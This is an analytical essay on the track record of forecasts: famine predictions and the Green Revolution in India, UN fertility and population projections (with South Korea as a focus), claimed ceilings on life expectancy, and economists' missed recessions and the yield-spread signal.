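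The evidence gives less support to Stone's claim that wheat grew at the expense of other crops. Between 1966–67 and 1971–72, the area under wheat increased by 6.3 million hectares. The area under coarse cereals such as millet and maize shrank by 1.5 million, while rice gained 2.5 million and pulses barely changed. Because 1966–67 was a drought year, the comparison overstates growth, but total foodgrain area in 1971–72 was also about 5% above its 1964–65 level. Much of the new wheat must therefore have grown on land that was not taken from other foodgrains, perhaps because irrigation let farmers sow a second crop.

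The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without the new varieties. Stone's argument holds only if the growth of the 1950s and early 1960s would have continued by other means. India's foodgrain area had increased by only about 1% in the six years before the drought, so most further growth had to come from yields, and the old wheat would have fallen over if given much more fertiliser. Steady growth may therefore have depended on a new technology arriving as an old source of growth ran out.

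We also cannot divide the credit between the seeds and the fertiliser, because each one's share depends on which is added last. In an invented example, a field yields 0.9 tonnes with the old seed, 1.0 with the old seed and plenty of fertiliser, 0.9 with the new seed alone, and 1.8 with the new seed and plenty of fertiliser. Adding the fertiliser last credits it with the whole gain of 0.9 tonnes, while adding the new seed last credits the seed with 0.8. Stone remarks that without heavy fertiliser the new varieties were no better than many Indian ones, but they could still have been indispensable.

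At the other extreme, The Breakthrough Institute cites a 2021 study that estimated that a 10% increase in the adoption of high-yielding wheat and rice raised GDP per person by 15%. The channels it describes include cheaper food for city workers and the movement of farm labour into more productive jobs. An effect of that size would be very hard to reconcile with Stone's view that the new seeds added no food. But GDP per person is only an indirect measure of grain output. Countries that adopted the seeds quickly may also have done other things well, and any such estimate has to rule those out as the cause of the higher income.

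India's grain output up to 1980 fits a single step up better than a lasting rise in the growth rate. By about 1970, output was already 7% above the department's central projection. It then grew by 2.1% a year during the 1970s, almost the same as the 2.0% historical trend that Abel and Rojko had used. In Clements and Hendry's terms, this resembles a shift in level, and a forecaster who raised the starting point in 1970 and kept the old slope would have done well. The International Energy Agency made the same correction to its solar power forecasts year after year, but they kept failing because the slope was wrong.

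### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, forecasters can reasonably reply that their warning may have led people to prevent it. McCalla and Revoredo-Giha accept this defense for projections, and suggest that some deserve credit for the action they prompted. They judge a prediction, however, only by whether it comes true.

The reply needs limits, or no forecast of disaster could ever count as a false alarm. Two useful tests are whether the warning came before the action and whether people did roughly what it recommended. The famine books fail both. Borlaug had been breeding wheat for more than twenty years, and India had bought the seed, before either book came out. The Paddocks and Ehrlich recommended ending food aid to India, which would have made starvation more likely. Ehrlich had also ruled out this reply in advance by writing that the deaths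 would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

Earlier and more careful warnings have a stronger claim to have influenced governments. In 1963 Brown estimated how much fertiliser poor countries would need, and identified fertiliser combined with better technology as the most important way to grow more food. Governments then did much of what his calculation implied. It is hard to say how much such studies influenced them, because the drought and the humiliation of depending on American shipments were powerful reasons to act anyway.

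Ehrlich's warnings may have had more influence on population policy. He supported compulsory sterilisation for Indian men with three or more children. During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended many civil liberties, officials carried out more than six million sterilisations in 1976 alone, many of them on people threatened with losing jobs, rations or housing. The Breakthrough Institute links the book fairly directly to this campaign. That probably overstates Ehrlich's part, since the prime minister's son Sanjay drove the campaign for his own reasons, but fear of overpopulation made it easier to justify. The dispute over Ehrlich's reputation has continued since his death. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacks a tribute in a leading scientific journal for calling him a "visionary" without explaining what his vision for India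 involved.

The Paddocks and Ehrlich thus forecast a break in death rates that never came and missed a break in wheat yields that had already begun. A forecaster with a strong prior against breaks would have avoided the first error but been more likely to make the second. The agriculture department's economists did best because they started from the trend and adjusted it for a specific programme whose results they could look up, though they adjusted too little. India's government did not have to decide whether the famine forecasters were right. Buying the seed was a much smaller burden than another year of begging for wheat, so it was worth doing even if the chance of success was modest.

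## Births and lifespans in population projections

The United Nations has published world population projections since the 1950s, and most of the totals have been within a few per cent of the actual figures. In its 1968 revision, the UN projected 4.46 billion people for 1980, and the actual population was 4.44 billion. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares the revisions since then with recent estimates. Most were off by 1% to 2%, and none by more than 5%.

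The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), an American scientific review, reports slightly larger errors. It finds that the projections for 2000 were all too high, by between 1% and 7%, with the 1968 revision the furthest off. Part of the difference arises because the review took the population in 2000 to be 6.06 billion. The UN has since raised that estimate to about 6.15 billion, which reduces the 1968 error to a little over 5%.

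This is an impressive record, but world population can hardly change course quickly. Birth rates can, and forecasts of those have been much worse.

### Why the world total is the easy part

Nearly all population offices use the cohort-component method, which divides a population by age and sex. At each step the forecaster moves the survivors up one age group, adds the babies that women of each age are assumed to have, and adds or subtracts migrants. These steps are arithmetic, and the forecaster's judgment goes into choosing the rates of birth, death and migration.

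Most of the people who will be alive in twenty years are alive already, so even a large error in the birth rate takes a long time to affect the total much. Suppose a country has 100 million people, 3 million births a year and 1 million deaths. After ten years it has 120 million. A forecaster who overestimates births by 10% expects 123 million, only 2.5% too high. But their forecast of the number of children under ten is about 10% too high, and a government that relied on it would build too many schools.

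Errors in different age groups also offset each other in the total population. The National Research Council examined UN projections for Europe and Northern America made between 1965 and 1990. Fifteen years ahead, the projections overstated the number of children under five by 12% and understated the number of people over 80 by 12%, because births fell faster and old people lived longer than the UN had assumed. For ages in between, errors for major regions were within 2%.

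The same thing happens between countries. On average, projections for a single country were less than 5% out after five years but 17% out after thirty, and a few were out by more than 50%. The UN's projections were much more accurate for large countries, which dominate the world total. Twenty years ahead, the average error was 4% for countries with over 100 million people and 19% for those with under a million. Some projections were wrong from the first year. Demographers had to cut their estimates of Nigeria's population by almost 30% because of its 1991 census.

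Birth rates are harder to forecast than the world's total population. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. At a rate of about 2.1, called replacement fertility, a population replaces itself without migration. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) ran the UN's fertility model on data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006 and compared its forecasts for 144 countries and territories with actual fertility over the next fifteen years. The forecasts were typically off by about 9%, several times the usual error for the world total. A good record on the total is therefore weak evidence that demographers can spot a change in fertility.

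### The baby boom

By the 1930s, American fertility had been falling for more than a century and was close to replacement. Demographers expected the population to stop growing within a few decades, including Pascal Whelpton, who had helped to develop the cohort-component method. *Forecasts of the Population of the United States, 1945–1975* (1947), which Whelpton led for the Census Bureau, projected in its medium series that the population would peak at about 165 million around 1990. The country passed 165 million in 1955 and had almost 250 million people in 1990.

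Births had already jumped by 1947, but forecasters attributed the increase to couples catching up after the Depression and the war. That was reasonable, and probably true of many births. But the total fertility rate kept rising, to about 3.7 in 1957. Women were marrying younger and having children sooner, which raised annual births more than it raised completed family size. Many projections made near the peak then assumed that large families would last, and missed the fall that followed, to below 1.8 by the mid-1970s.

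Whether the baby boom was a break in the trend depends on the period that matters to the forecast's user. Over two centuries, it was a temporary rise during a long decline in fertility, and the forecasters of the 1930s were right about the direction. But they were badly wrong about the thirty years that someone planning schools, houses or pensions in 1947 needed to know about.

### How the UN projects low fertility

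Whelpton's generation extended a decline that reversed. The UN later did the opposite and projected recoveries in many countries where fertility kept falling.

Until the 2008 revision of World Population Prospects, UN analysts chose one of three standard curves for a country whose fertility was falling, and held the rate constant once it reached 1.85 children per woman. If a country was already below 1.85, they raised its projected rate by 0.05 every five years until it reached that level.

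*Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes the statistical model that replaced this rule in the 2010 revision. The model divides a country's fertility history into three phases. In the first, fertility is high and stable, and every country has now left this phase. In the second, fertility falls slowly at first, fastest about halfway down, and slowly again near replacement. One country's data are too few to estimate this curve precisely, so the model also uses data from other countries. In the third, fertility recovers. A country entered this phase after its fertility rate had risen in two successive five-year periods while below 2 children per woman. By 2010, 21 countries had done so: 19 in Europe, plus the United States and Singapore.

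In the recovery phase the model uses this equation:

next rate = μ + ρ × (current rate − μ) + noise

Here μ is the long-run mean and ρ is the share of the gap that remains after a five-year step. Raftery and colleagues report that the 2010 revision set μ at 2.1 for every country, and that data from the 21 countries gave a ρ of 0.89. About 11% of the gap therefore closes every five years. (The UN's own later account gives 1.85 as the long-run level in that revision, but Raftery and colleagues built the model and are explicit about 2.1.)

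For a country at 0.75 with a long-run mean of 1.5, closing a tenth of the gap per step, the projection without noise is:

| Steps of five years | Gap to the mean | Total fertility rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.547 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.492 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.443 | 1.06 |
| 15 | 0.154 | 1.35 |

This seemingly modest recovery makes a large difference over a lifetime. At a constant fertility rate of 0.75 children per woman, each generation is about 36% as large as its parents' and 13% as large as its grandparents'. At 1.35, the figures are 64% and 41%.

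The equation has the same form as the shifted-mean model of Clements and Hendry, and the same weakness if the true mean has fallen.

In 2012 the demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu objected that a long-run mean of 2.1 children per woman was much too high for South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. The UN had taken its evidence of recovery mostly from Europe, while the five economies' own statistical offices projected lower rates and surveys showed little desire for more children. Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the objection, but they produced a version of the model in which each country has its own long-run mean. The change made little difference for most of the 21 countries. For Singapore, the only one of the five then counted as recovering, the mean fell from 2.1 to 1.5.

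The UN adopted country-specific means, and since 2022 it has worked in single years instead of five-year steps. A ρ of 0.89 over five years means closing 2.3% of the gap to the mean each year. According to the UN Population Division's *WPP2024 Methodology* (2024), 39 countries and territories had entered the recovery phase by 2023. Their average projected fertility rate in 2100 is 1.62, with a 95% range of 1.33 to 1.85. Singapore, whose rate was 0.87 in 2025, is no longer among them.

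South Korea's fertility has not recovered, but the UN still projects a rise there. For a country in the second phase, the UN simulates 2,000 futures. In each one, fertility falls and eventually switches to recovery, and the central projection is the mean of all 2,000. As *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* (2017) points out, such a country has no recovery from which to estimate a long-run mean, so the model has to draw one from the countries that have recovered.

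A country where fertility falls and never rises contributes nothing to the model's estimate of where fertility eventually settles, which biases the estimate upward. The bias is reduced because a country stays in the recovery group if its rate falls again, and such relapses have pulled the average well below 2.1. But further decline in South Korea cannot lower the model's long-run mean until South Korea has had a recovery.

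### South Korea's rate and its forecasters

South Korea's total fertility rate fell from 1.13 in 2006 to 0.81 in 2021. The rule in the 2008 revision would have projected a rise to 1.28 by 2021, and the 2010 equation would have given 1.42 if the country had counted as recovering. The UN's model also produced a rise when Ciganda and colleagues ran it on data up to 2006.

That was close to the UN's low variant, which subtracts half a child per woman from the medium projection and had no probability attached. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Demographic Trends Continue to Decline* (2022) noted that the country's population was following the UN's most negative projections. The forum post *Why has the number of births declined everywhere, all at once* cites the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch's observation that the UN had predicted 350,000 South Korean births in 2023. There were 230,000,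 so the prediction was about 50% too high.

South Korea's statistical office was more pessimistic than the UN and still had to revise its forecasts downwards. The table compares two of its forecasts, reported by The Japan Times (2023), with the UN's old rule and what happened.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UN rule of 2008, applied from 2006 | 1.28 in 2021 | 0.81 |
| Statistical office, 2021 | Low of 0.70 in 2024, then a rise | Low of 0.72 in 2023, then a rise |
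| Statistical office, 2023 | Fall to 0.65 in 2025 | About 0.8 |

The 2021 forecast was nearly right. Two years later, after more bad news, the office forecast a later recovery and a lower trough, just before the rate began to rise. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that by August 2026 the rate had risen for a second year. Two years are far too few to establish a recovery, and some of the increase may come from weddings that couples put off during the pandemic. Still, the rate rose from 0.72 to about 0.8, roughly the increase that takes five years in the illustration above.

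Forecasters badly misjudged births but predicted the share of older people fairly accurately. The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* reports that projections starting from 2015 put the share of people aged 65 and over at 17.2% in 2022, close to the actual 17.4%.

### Will low fertility recover?

The best reason to expect fertility to recover is that it has done so in many countries. During the 1990s it fell below 1.3 children per woman in much of southern, central and eastern Europe, and in the following decade it rose in most of these countries.

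Much of the rise came from a change in the timing of births. Suppose every woman eventually has 1.8 children, but women are postponing births so that the average age at birth rises by 0.2 years each year. Births that would have fallen in one year are spread over a longer period, and the total fertility rate drops to 1.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.44. When the postponement stops, the rate returns to 1.8, even though each woman still has the same number of children. A forecaster who knows that women in a country are postponing births therefore has a better and more specific reason to expect a rise than a general belief that things return to normal.

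But the European recoveries mostly did not last. Ciganda and colleagues found 55 countries and territories whose fertility rate had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those it has since fallen back below 1.5. Both sides of the argument can cite these data, because the base rate for a rebound is 73% if any rise of at least 0.2 counts and at most 15% if the rate must also be above 1.5 today.

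East Asia gives more reason to doubt projected recoveries in fertility. Four populations had fertility rates below 1.2 in 2006: Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea. The UN's model and the two that Ciganda and colleagues built all projected increases, but all four rates fell. People there were marrying later or not at all, and unlike in much of Europe, few had children outside marriage, so postponed births were more likely never to happen. Financial incentives have not obviously helped. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, and its fertility rate is at a record low.

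Some demographers also suspect a trap, in which people who grow up among small families come to want small families themselves. The UN cites this work to support its projection that fertility will stay low in the near future in countries that show no sign of an upturn, and it cites the European recoveries to support a later rise.

The backtest by Ciganda and colleagues suggests that assuming recovery reduced accuracy less than critics might expect. Extending each country's recent trend gave a typical error of 12.6%, against 9.0% for the UN's model and 8.4% for their neural network, which uses only past fertility rates. The difference between the UN's model and the neural network could be chance. Assuming that declines slow and stop was therefore much more accurate than assuming that they continue, at least across all 144 populations taken together.

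Where fertility was already below 1.5 children per woman, the UN model's forecasts were too high by 0.08 on average and by 0.12 in their last five years. Its forecasts were better mainly in countries where fertility rose strongly, and most of those rises have since reversed. The result depends on when the test ends. In 60 cases that started below 1.5, fertility was higher fifteen years later. It has since fallen below that later level in 51 of them, and in 31 it is below where it started.

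The more important error may concern countries where fertility has not yet reached its lowest level. Fertility above about 1.5 births per woman tended to keep falling over the next fifteen years, while the UN's model projected a slight rise from starting levels up to about 1.66. For populations with fertility between 1.5 and replacement, almost 20% of outcomes fell below the model's 80% range, when only 10% should have. Of 130 countries and territories, 44 had fertility below 1.5 in 2023. The UN projects that 42 will in 2038, and the neural network projects 58.

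Neither model overestimated fertility everywhere. In countries at or above replacement, actual fertility was higher than the UN's model projected, by an average of 0.09 children per woman. Lowering every UN projection because of South Korea would have made the forecasts for many poorer countries worse.

### What the 2024 revision changed

The UN has lowered its long-range population projections. In 2019 it projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with growth continuing into the next century. According to Voronoi's summary of the next two editions, the UN projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in 2086 in its 2022 edition and just under 10.3 billion in 2084 in its 2024 edition. The 2024 revision, still the UN Population Division's latest in October 2026, projects 10.2 billion people in 2100, 700 million fewer than the UN expected in 2013. Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s,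 United Nations says* (2024) attributes this reduction partly to low fertility in the largest countries, especially China.

The UN's revised projections still assume that fertility will recover. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN projects that fertility will rise to an average of 1.4 children per woman by 2100. South Korea's rate is projected to rise from about 0.7, but its population still falls from 52 million in 2026 to 22 million in 2100, according to Our World in Data. Since 2010 the UN has lowered both the starting point and the long-run mean of its fertility projections, so it has corrected them more than the International Energy Agency corrected its solar power forecasts.

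The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN's population projections are still far too high. In a paper that Aris describes, they expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, nearly thirty years before the UN's date. They estimate that global fertility is already at or below replacement, which they put at 2.2 births per woman because more children die young in poor countries. Of the 236 national fertility trends they fitted, 219 point downwards and none has levelled off. In 37 countries with recent data, births were 1.65 million, or 9.3%, below the UN's projections.

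That shortfall is large for projections only a few years old. But it implies the UN had projected about 18 million births in those countries, out of roughly 130 million worldwide. The answer for the world depends heavily on Africa and South Asia, where many births go unregistered, so demographers have to estimate fertility from surveys and censuses. The finding that no trend has levelled off is also less decisive than it sounds, since a forecaster in 1935 could have said much the same about the United States.

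Small differences in assumed fertility lead to very large differences in projected population after 2100. *Long-term population projections* (2024) shows that the size at which the world's population might eventually stabilise depends on when fertility starts to rise towards replacement. Nobody has a base rate for when that happens, because no large population has yet come out of a long period of very low fertility.

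### Lifespans and their broken ceilings

The common mistake in forecasting lifespans was to expect a long trend to stop. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that average life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. Women in New Zealand had already passed that figure in 1921, but he had no data for them.

In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel (2002) collected published ceilings on life expectancy and found that countries had exceeded them, on average, about five years after publication. They also plotted the highest female life expectancy in any country in each year. It rose in nearly a straight line, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to about 85 in Japan in 2000, or almost three months per year. The ceilings were guesses about where a trend had to end, like the floor costs in models of solar power.

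The UN's method sets no ceiling on life expectancy but limits how fast it can rise. Raftery and colleagues used the trend in record life expectancy to cap a country's long-run gain at 1.15 years in every five. Earlier UN projections had mostly been too low, with some exceptions. In sub-Saharan Africa, life expectancy was almost 5 years lower than the UN had projected twenty years earlier, partly because of HIV/AIDS. Among Russian men, it fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994.

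In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that life expectancy in Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries rose more slowly from 1990 to 2019 than before. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will live to 100 unless medicine can slow ageing. Olshansky had argued for a life expectancy limit near 85 as early as 1990, so readers may reasonably suspect a strong prior, but life expectancy gains did slow over the period studied.

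It also has a simple cause. Where people live to 80 on average, saving one newborn in 80 adds about a year to life expectancy. If an 80-year-old has ten years left, adding a year by saving people of that age requires saving about one in ten. Rich countries have already prevented most childhood deaths, so the remaining gains have to come from the old.

José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas (2025) reached a similar result by following people born in the same year. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, they forecast lifespans in 23 rich countries for people born between 1939 and 2000. Depending on the method, life expectancy gains from one birth year to the next were 37% to 52% smaller than for people born earlier in the century, and no generation was forecast to live to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown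 came from trends in deaths before the age of five, which are already recorded for these generations, so that part of the result hardly depends on a forecast.

People who named a maximum life expectancy were usually wrong, but their record is weaker evidence against this research than it first appears, because the new studies mainly measure how much the rise has slowed. Faster progress against the diseases of old age could still restore the old pace, as falling deaths from heart disease helped to sustain it after about 1970. A forecaster who extends Oeppen and Vaupel's straight line now has to assume that similar progress will happen again.

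## Recessions that economists missed, and one they forecast that did not come

Forecasts of economic growth can be checked within two years, while forecasts of births and lifespans may take decades to check. Recessions also happen often enough to count. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted a year as a recession if the country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%.

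The private forecasts are averages of the forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collects from business economists each month. Only five of the 153 recessions were predicted by the average forecast made in April of the year before. The last column of the table is the outcome minus the forecast, in percentage points.

| Forecast made in | Recessions forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms | Average error in recession years |
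|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | −5.9 |
| October, year before | 14 | 139 | 18 | −4.8 |
| April, same year | 84 | 69 | 27 | −2.0 |
| October, same year | 118 | 35 | 33 | −0.4 |

Someone who never forecast a recession would have been wrong 153 times. Counting both missed recessions and false alarms, the consensus did no better in the year before the one being forecast. It was wrong 156 times in April and 157 times in October. By April of the year being forecast, it was wrong only 96 times.

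The few early warnings were informative. When the October consensus pointed to a recession in the following year, one came in 14 of 32 cases, or 44%, almost four times the base rate.

The sample is smaller than it looks because 40 of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, in a single worldwide slump, and Greece appears six times, once for each year from 2008 to 2013. All five of the recessions forecast by April came after 2007. Some of these forecasts may have predicted only that an existing slump would continue, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

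### How the forecasts moved

Forecasts for a recession year started out like those for any other year, at around 3% growth in advanced economies and 4.5% in emerging ones. They began to fall below the norm in the middle of the year before the recession. Economists then kept cutting them month after month until December of the recession year, when the forecasts roughly matched the fall in output. For Argentina in 2001, the consensus forecast went from growth of about 4% to a fall of about 4% over 24 months.

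The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world economy, did almost exactly as badly as private forecasters. Its forecasts from April of the year before missed 147 of the 153 recessions, and its errors had a correlation of more than 0.9 with theirs. In forecasts from October of the year before, the consensus was more accurate than the IMF for 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant for only 14.

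The IMF's record looks worse in a broader sample. BNN Bloomberg (2019) describes the economist Andrew Brigden's count of downturns since 1988, which includes countries as small as Nauru. The IMF had forecast fewer than a quarter of these downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred, compared with just over half in the sample of 63 countries.

Economists missed booms as well. An and colleagues identified 175 years in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Forecasts for those years also began near the norm and moved too little, and even in December of the boom year they were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Fear of embarrassment might stop a forecaster from predicting a recession, but it doesn't obviously explain missing a boom. An and colleagues therefore lean towards explaining the misses by a lack of information, including economic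 models that can't produce large swings away from a steady path.

Even good forecasts can have large errors in extreme years. Suppose a coin toss decides each year whether growth is 0% or 4%. The best forecast is 2% every year, and it will be two points too high in every bad year and two points too low in every good one. Someone who looks only at the bad years will wrongly conclude that the forecaster is too optimistic.

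### Nordhaus's test for slow revision

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test that avoids this problem because it uses every year. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. Nobody should be able to predict how such a forecast will change. If economists cut a forecast from 3% to 2% in October, and their past behaviour suggests another cut of half a point by April, they should have gone straight to 1.5%. The test fits this equation:

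later revision = a + b × earlier revision + noise

If a forecast is efficient, b is zero. A positive b means that one cut tends to follow another, so the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of them. He gave a psychological explanation, that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly".

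An and colleagues applied the test to their 1,306 cases, comparing revisions between October and the following April with revisions over the next six months. They found that b was 0.35 for the consensus and 0.21 for the IMF. This means that when private forecasters cut a forecast by one point over the winter, they typically cut it by about another third of a point by autumn.

Psychology may not be the whole explanation, because averaging forecasts can also make revisions look gradual. If half of all economists react to bad news in October and the other half in April, the average moves twice even though each economist revised only once. The IMF publishes a single forecast, and for advanced economies its b was only 0.09, barely distinguishable from zero.

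Correcting for slow revision would have removed about half of the error in economists' April forecasts for recession years, but less than a tenth of the error in their forecasts from the previous October. Between October and April, they cut their forecasts by an average of 2.8 points, which left them 2.0 points too high. With b at 0.35, they should have cut another 1.0 point in April. In October, they had cut by only 1.0 point and were still 4.8 points too high, so the same correction would have removed less than 0.4 points. The October estimate assumes that b was similar for the earlier revisions, which An and colleagues did not test, but b would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

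They also found that b was close to zero in recession years, so economists seem to react faster in bad times. But a forecaster in April could not have used this result, because nobody yet knew for certain which years would be recessions.

### The forecasts before and during the 2008 crisis

The forecasts of American growth in 2009 followed the usual pattern. One set comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* (2008) gives the survey's February 2008 figures, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009) gives the later ones. CBS News (2008) reported the IMF's figure.

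| Forecast made in | Forecaster | US growth in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | Private consensus | about 3% |
| February 2008 | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.8% |
| April 2008 | IMF | 0.6% |
| November 2008 | Survey of Professional Forecasters | −0.2% |
| February 2009 | Survey of Professional Forecasters | −2.0% |
| | Outcome | −2.8% |

In April 2008 the IMF (2008) did forecast a "mild recession" in the United States, with growth of 0.5% for the year. The outcome was −0.3%. Its larger mistake was to underestimate how deep the slump would be and how far it would spread. It forecast world growth of 3.7% in 2008, with a 25% chance of 3% or less, which it regarded as a global recession (Lall, 2008, *IMF Predicts Slower World Growth Amid Serious Market Crisis*).

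Forecasters were also more worried than their central forecasts suggested. In February 2008 the professional forecasters expected growth of 0.7% in the current quarter but put the chance of a downturn in that quarter at 47%.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York missed the Great Recession by more than their past errors suggested was likely. In October 2007 they forecast growth of 2.6% during 2008. Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, calculated from past errors that the outcome should have been within 1.3 percentage points of this forecast 70% of the time. It was 5.9 points lower, at −3.3%. Potter's figure compares the end of 2008 with the end of 2007, so it is much worse than the average for the year. Their April 2008 forecast of unemployment in late 2009 was 4.4 points too low, equal to more than six million people and, if errors were normally distributed,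 about six standard deviations.

Those past errors came from 1986 to 2006, a calm period that economists call the Great Moderation. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) tried to measure how far the calm years explained why the recession had appeared nearly impossible. Clements and Hendry's warning about ranges that leave out breaks applies here.

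Until the autumn of 2008, the New York economists put the chance of a recession as deep as the one that came at less than 15%. When the Harvard economist Robert Barro saw a calculation of this kind, he pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as share prices had in countries that suffered depressions. Taking this into account raised the probability to about 50%.

### Whether the IMF had the information

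The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (2011) studied why the Fund had given so little warning. It blamed groupthink, poor methods for linking banks to the wider economy, and a general belief that a major financial crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. Staff also felt pressure to conform.

According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, staff ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth, household debt and risky financial products. A lack of data was not a main cause. In April 2008 the IMF estimated, without new access to data, that financial losses could reach $1 trillion. Officials in some rich countries called the estimate alarmist. That summer the Fund's management said "the worst news are behind us".

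In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave one of the clearest warnings. He argued that financial innovation could make a crisis more likely under certain conditions, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that his speech changed neither the Fund's work programme nor its main publications. Most staff thought financial markets were inherently stable and gave his scenario a low probability.

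Before the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF was warning that America's large external deficit could cause a sudden collapse of the dollar. When the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety. The Fund had missed the crisis and warned of a collapse that didn't happen, so a general reluctance to predict sudden changes can't have been its only problem.

The evaluation makes a good case that the IMF neglected evidence, but the right warning is easier to pick out after a crisis. Rajan spoke of preparing for "the low probability but highly costly downturn", so even if every economist at the IMF had agreed with him, the central forecast for 2008 would hardly have changed. But they would have had more reason to examine the banks, which they could have done without knowing when a crisis would start.

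### The gap between long and short interest rates

Forecasters can have more confidence in a warning sign that has been tested over several decades. Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, tested one such sign, the yield spread, which is the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds minus the rate on three-month bills. The spread is usually positive, but it narrows or turns negative when the central bank raises short-term rates to slow the economy, and the economy tends to weaken a few quarters later.

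Their model has only one input:

probability that GDP falls in a given quarter = N(a + b × earlier spread)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. With invented values of −0.5 for a and −0.6 for b, a spread of 2 points gives a probability of 4%, zero gives 31%, and −1.5 points gives 66%.

Rudebusch and Williams re-estimated a and b for each quarter, using only data available at the time. They compared the resulting forecasts with those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which since 1968 has asked economists for the probability that GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. The economists did slightly better for the current quarter, as one would expect from people who follow the monthly news. The model was more accurate three and four quarters ahead, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

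GDP fell in 19 of about 150 quarters in the sample. A forecaster who gave this base rate of about 12% as the probability every time would have had a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 0.33. Four quarters ahead, the yield-spread model's error was 0.311 and the economists' was 0.342. The model's average squared error was roughly a tenth lower than the base rate's, while the economists' was slightly higher. Nobody knew the exact base rate in advance, so this comparison is a little unfair to both.

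From 1988 to early 2007 GDP fell in only four quarters. The model's error in this period was 0.220, almost the same as that of a constant forecast at the base rate, but the economists' error was 0.259. Even in long expansions they kept putting the chance that GDP would fall four quarters ahead at about 20%. Their probabilities overstated the average risk of a downturn and did not distinguish dangerous years from safe ones, which is a different fault from believing that recessions don't happen.

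The yield spread's record had been well known since the late 1980s. Rudebusch and Williams write that forecasters often acknowledged this record but then explained why special circumstances made it irrelevant this time. Their result held when Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, repeated the comparison with the 2007–09 recession included and with different periods and measures of output. *Forecasting Recessions*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a second successful replication, by Coe and Vahey (2024).

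### The recession forecast for 2023

In the autumn of 2022 the yield spread turned negative, and it stayed negative for about two years. The Federal Reserve was raising short-term rates from near zero to more than 5% to bring down inflation. A negative spread is a recession signal, and this time most economists expected a recession. In a Wall Street Journal survey that October, economists put the chance of one within a year at 63% on average. GDP instead grew by almost 3% in both 2023 and 2024.

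Economists were also slow to accept good news. In February 2024 they raised their growth forecast for that year from 1.7% to 2.4%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Higher Output Growth and Brighter Labor Market in 2024* (2024). By August the forecast had reached 2.6%, according to its *Third Quarter 2024 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). Nordhaus's test is designed to detect several small revisions in the same direction, although one year proves little.

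The signal may have failed because long-term rates also fall below short-term ones when investors expect inflation to come down. In late 2022 investors could reasonably expect lower inflation, and therefore lower short-term rates, without expecting a recession. Many American households also had fixed-rate mortgages, so higher interest rates affected them slowly. Forecasters who cited special circumstances were right in 2022, although such forecasters had usually been wrong before.

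One false alarm should reduce confidence in the yield spread without destroying it. Suppose that someone considered it equally likely that the spread still worked, and gave a 65% chance of recession, or that it had become useless and the chance was the usual 12%. After a year with no recession, the probability that it still works is

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.88) ≈ 28%

Someone who started out 90% sure that it worked would still be 78% sure.

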